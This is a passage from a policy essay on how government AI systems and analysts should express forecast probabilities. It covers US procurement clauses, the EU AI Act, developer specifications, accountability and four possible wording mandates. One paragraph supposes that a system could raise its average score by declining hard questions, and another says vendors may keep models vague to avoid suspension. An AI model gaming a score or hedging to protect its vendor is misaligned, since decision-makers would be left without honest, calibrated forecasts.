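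Under this wording, a system could write that there is a 35% chance of a halt to gas exports, that a halt is unlikely, or that the situation remains uncertain. The last statement is nearly useless to the energy minister and may mislead her, as the "no guarantee" wording misled readers of the drug-trial consent form. The order's wording is also more about the strength of evidence than about probability. We have reliable information about a fair coin, so a model could arguably satisfy the order without mentioning that heads has only a 50% chance.

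The White House budget office (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to put the principles into new contracts for language models and to collect certain documents from vendors, including an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. Agencies can also ask vendors how a system is instructed to respond when information is incomplete or contradictory, and request test scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions. An agency could use this option to ask for calibration results, though the memo doesn't mention them. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

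Later documents apply the requirement to contracts. The Department of Energy (2026) applied the memo to its own contracts in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, issued a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the clause as requiring the contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy. The clause repeats the order's words on uncertainty, but as written, the contractor rather than the model "must acknowledge uncertainty". The government may run automated tests of a model's truthfulness and suspend its use at any time. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause also covers document tools with a built-in language model, if the model is a material feature and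 the tool handles government data. The clause can therefore apply to the program that shortens a brief as well as the one that wrote it.

The Pentagon followed on 20 October with a memo that calls compliance mandatory and supplies template language for contracts. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) lists US Special Operations Command, where the analyst in the Chinese ship incident worked, among the recipients. But OMB encourages but doesn't require agencies to apply its rules to national security systems, which under US law include systems used for intelligence. So intelligence reports are subject to a strict rule on wording that was written for human analysts, while the rules written for AI systems mostly bind other departments and don't prescribe wording. Agencies can adapt the Pentagon's templates, so one that wants percentages could require them in its contract.

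### European law and developers' own rules

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions for use of high-risk systems must state their accuracy levels and the metrics behind them. A recital, an explanatory passage that precedes the law's articles, adds that providers should communicate this information clearly and without misleading statements, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*. Another article, on transparency, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output.

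These duties concern the system as a whole. If the instructions include a figure of 90% accuracy on a test, the energy minister can't work out from it how probable a halt to gas exports is, or whether the system is more accurate on questions about gas than about elections. The figure could help her staff decide how much to rely on the system, provided that the test questions resembled hers.

Providers also have time to prepare. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments the European Parliament adopted in June 2026 mostly gave Brussels more time. The accuracy duties now start on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The first group includes systems used in policing, border control and hiring. A system that briefs ministers on foreign affairs probably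 falls outside both groups, and the Act exempts systems used only for defence or national security.

Developers' specifications address the problem more directly, because they describe what a model should write. In its constitution for Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to be calibrated and to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Neither document includes a standard scale or requires percentages.

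OpenAI's ranking doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it answers without hedging. Suppose the five results, from a confident right answer to a confident wrong one, score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a confident answer earns 4*p* − 2 points on average and a hedged one earns 2*p* − 1. The model should then answer confidently when *p* is above 50%, decline to answer when it is below, and never hedge. If a confident error loses 5 points instead of 2, a confident answer earns 7*p* − 5 on average, and the model should hedge when *p* is between 50 and 80%. Both sets of points fit the ranking, so a buyer who wants to know what a hedge from such a model means has to measure it.

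Professional standards for analysts also leave the format open. IALEIA's *Intelligence Analysis Standards* (2026), from an international association of law enforcement analysts, says that reports should "clearly specify confidence levels" and that AI-assisted work must be reproducible and auditable. A chatbot may give a different percentage the next time someone asks, so an analyst who wants to meet that standard should save the question, the model version and the answer.

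So among these rules, the two intelligence scales prescribe words and EFSA prefers numbers. The rules written for AI systems prescribe neither.

### Who answers for a bad forecast

Rules on format also affect whether anyone can hold the forecaster to account. An adviser who writes that the ceasefire "could well collapse" can say she warned the minister if it collapses, and that she only said "could" if it holds. A standard scale makes this harder. If an agency has called 100 events "likely" and only 40 have happened, something is wrong with its forecasts, because "likely" means at least 55% on the scale. But if 60 have happened, the record looks fine even if the analysts' credences were all 79%. If the agency had recorded those numbers, people could see that the analysts were overconfident by 19 points.

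ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments to minimise the risk of being wrong, but the lava experiment by Jenkins, Harris and Lark shows why they might do so. A forecaster loses credibility when an improbable event happens, and loses more if she said "unlikely" than if she said "20%". If an adviser makes 50 well-calibrated forecasts of 20% in a year, about 10 of the events will happen. A rule that makes her write "unlikely" does more damage to her reputation each time, although she has made no mistake.

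Blame can also distort the forecasts themselves. Suppose an agency's reputation suffers nine times as much when it calls an attack "unlikely" and the attack happens as when it calls one "likely" and there is no attack. If the chance of an attack is *p*, the agency can expect blame of 9*p* for writing "unlikely" and 1 − *p* for writing "likely", so it minimises blame by writing "likely" whenever *p* is above 10%. Its minister would learn to discount the word, and would then have no way to tell when the chance was 80%. The Brier score removes this incentive only if the minister judges the agency by the score and not by the most recent disaster.

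Although an AI system has no career to protect, its developer has contracts to protect and decides how the model hedges. GSA's power to suspend a model at any time could strengthen the incentive to hedge. If officials suspend a model because an event that it put at 20% happened, vendors will learn to keep their models vague, and they can use the contract's wording on uncertainty to justify it. A fair test of truthfulness would need a large set of past forecasts. According to Will, the clause also requires the contractor to tell the government within seven days about a material change that degrades the truthfulness of the output. This provision is more useful for testing truthfulness, because an agency with a track record for one version of a model needs to know when that record may no longer apply.

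The agency also has a reputation to protect, and it can now blame someone else for its mistakes. OMB expects its rules to keep humans accountable for decisions that involve language models, but if a minister acts on a wrong figure, her officials may tell her that the model produced it, and the vendor may say that the officials asked the wrong question. A saved record of the question and answer would settle that dispute.

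Scoring has its own loopholes. A vendor that can choose the questions will choose easy ones, such as whether each of a long list of improbable coups will happen, so the ministry should choose the questions. A system that declines a question should receive a default forecast for it, such as the base rate. Otherwise, it could raise its average score by declining hard questions.

### Four possible mandates

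A government that wants a rule for its AI systems has four main options. Applied to the 35% chance of a halt to gas exports, they would work like this:

- Words from a standard scale: the brief says "unlikely".
- Numbers always: the brief says "35%".
- Both: the brief says "35% (unlikely)".
- A stored number: the system saves 35% with the claim, and each reader chooses to see the figure, the word or both.

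The best argument for requiring words from a standard scale is that it would change the least. Agencies already have the scales, their readers already see the terms, and software can enforce their use. The seven bands lose little accuracy when the reader knows them, and they leave out digits that the system may not be accurate enough to justify. But many readers don't interpret the words according to the scale, even after seeing it. The requirement also makes less sense for AI systems than for people. An analyst may never have had a figure in mind, so she loses nothing by using a word. A forecasting system has usually calculated one, and the rule would make it discard the number that the energy minister needs to compare with her 30% threshold.

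A rule that always requires numbers would give policymakers a specific figure. Numbers also survive translation and summarising better than words, and they make it possible to score every forecast that has a clear outcome. The most serious objection is that people or systems will invent figures to comply. An analyst might write 60% only because the form requires a number, and a chatbot will always supply one. There is also some evidence that requiring percentages makes less skilled forecasters give more extreme estimates.

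The right response depends on why a figure is hard to give. If someone asks whether relations with a neighbour will "improve", a percentage is meaningless until the ministry defines what would count as improvement. If the event is clear but the evidence is thin, the system can honestly give a rough figure and describe the evidence, since the minister will have to decide even without a figure. To test whether a figure has any basis, officials can ask the system the same question in several separate conversations. If the answers run from 20% to 70%, the brief should state that the system has no stable estimate. A rule that requires numbers therefore needs an exemption like EFSA's, with a written reason for each use so that officials don't exempt every awkward question.

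The other danger is that officials will treat a threshold as an automatic trigger, moving the relief depot at 36% and leaving it at 34%. An honest error that close to the threshold costs little. With a threshold of 35% and £10 million at stake, leaving the depot when the true chance is 36% costs only £0.1 million more on average than moving it. Deliberate manipulation is a greater danger. A department that knows about the trigger and doesn't want to pay for the move only has to lower the forecast by two points, perhaps by rewording the question until the system gives a low enough figure. A forecast that fluctuates between 34% and 36% could also send the trucks back and forth at £3.5 million a trip. Crossing a threshold should prompt someone to review the decision, and the ministry should set the wording of the question in advance.

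Requiring both formats would satisfy ICD 203 and still give the minister her figure. The word also helps readers catch a copying error, but it adds little else. "Unlikely" can also hurt the forecaster's credibility, though less when the number comes first. If both are required, the software should look up the word from the figure, because a model's own wording may change from one week to the next. A brief for several countries would need several words for one number, and the words are then probably not worth including.

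The fourth option separates what the system records from what the reader sees. The system would save the figure, the exact question with its deadline, the evidence, the date and the model version. An agency could then score every forecast, even if nobody displayed the number, and another AI system that shortened the brief could copy the figure instead of guessing it from "unlikely". Readers who dislike percentages could have words, as some patients prefer. None of the rules above requires such a record. Auditors would like it because an inquiry after a disaster could find the 35% forecast that the minister chose not to see. Officials may resist it for the same reason, and some might stop asking the system questions whose answers they don't want on file.

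Storage is easier to defend than letting readers choose the display freely. People don't always prefer the format that they understand best. A minister could also switch to words because "unlikely" suits a decision that she has already made. At a cabinet meeting, she might have "unlikely" on her screen while the finance minister has "35%", and they could argue for some time before noticing that they have the same forecast. Kent's colleagues had a similar problem in 1951, when they agreed on a phrase without agreeing on the odds. Letting readers add a word or a chart but not remove the figure would avoid most of these problems.
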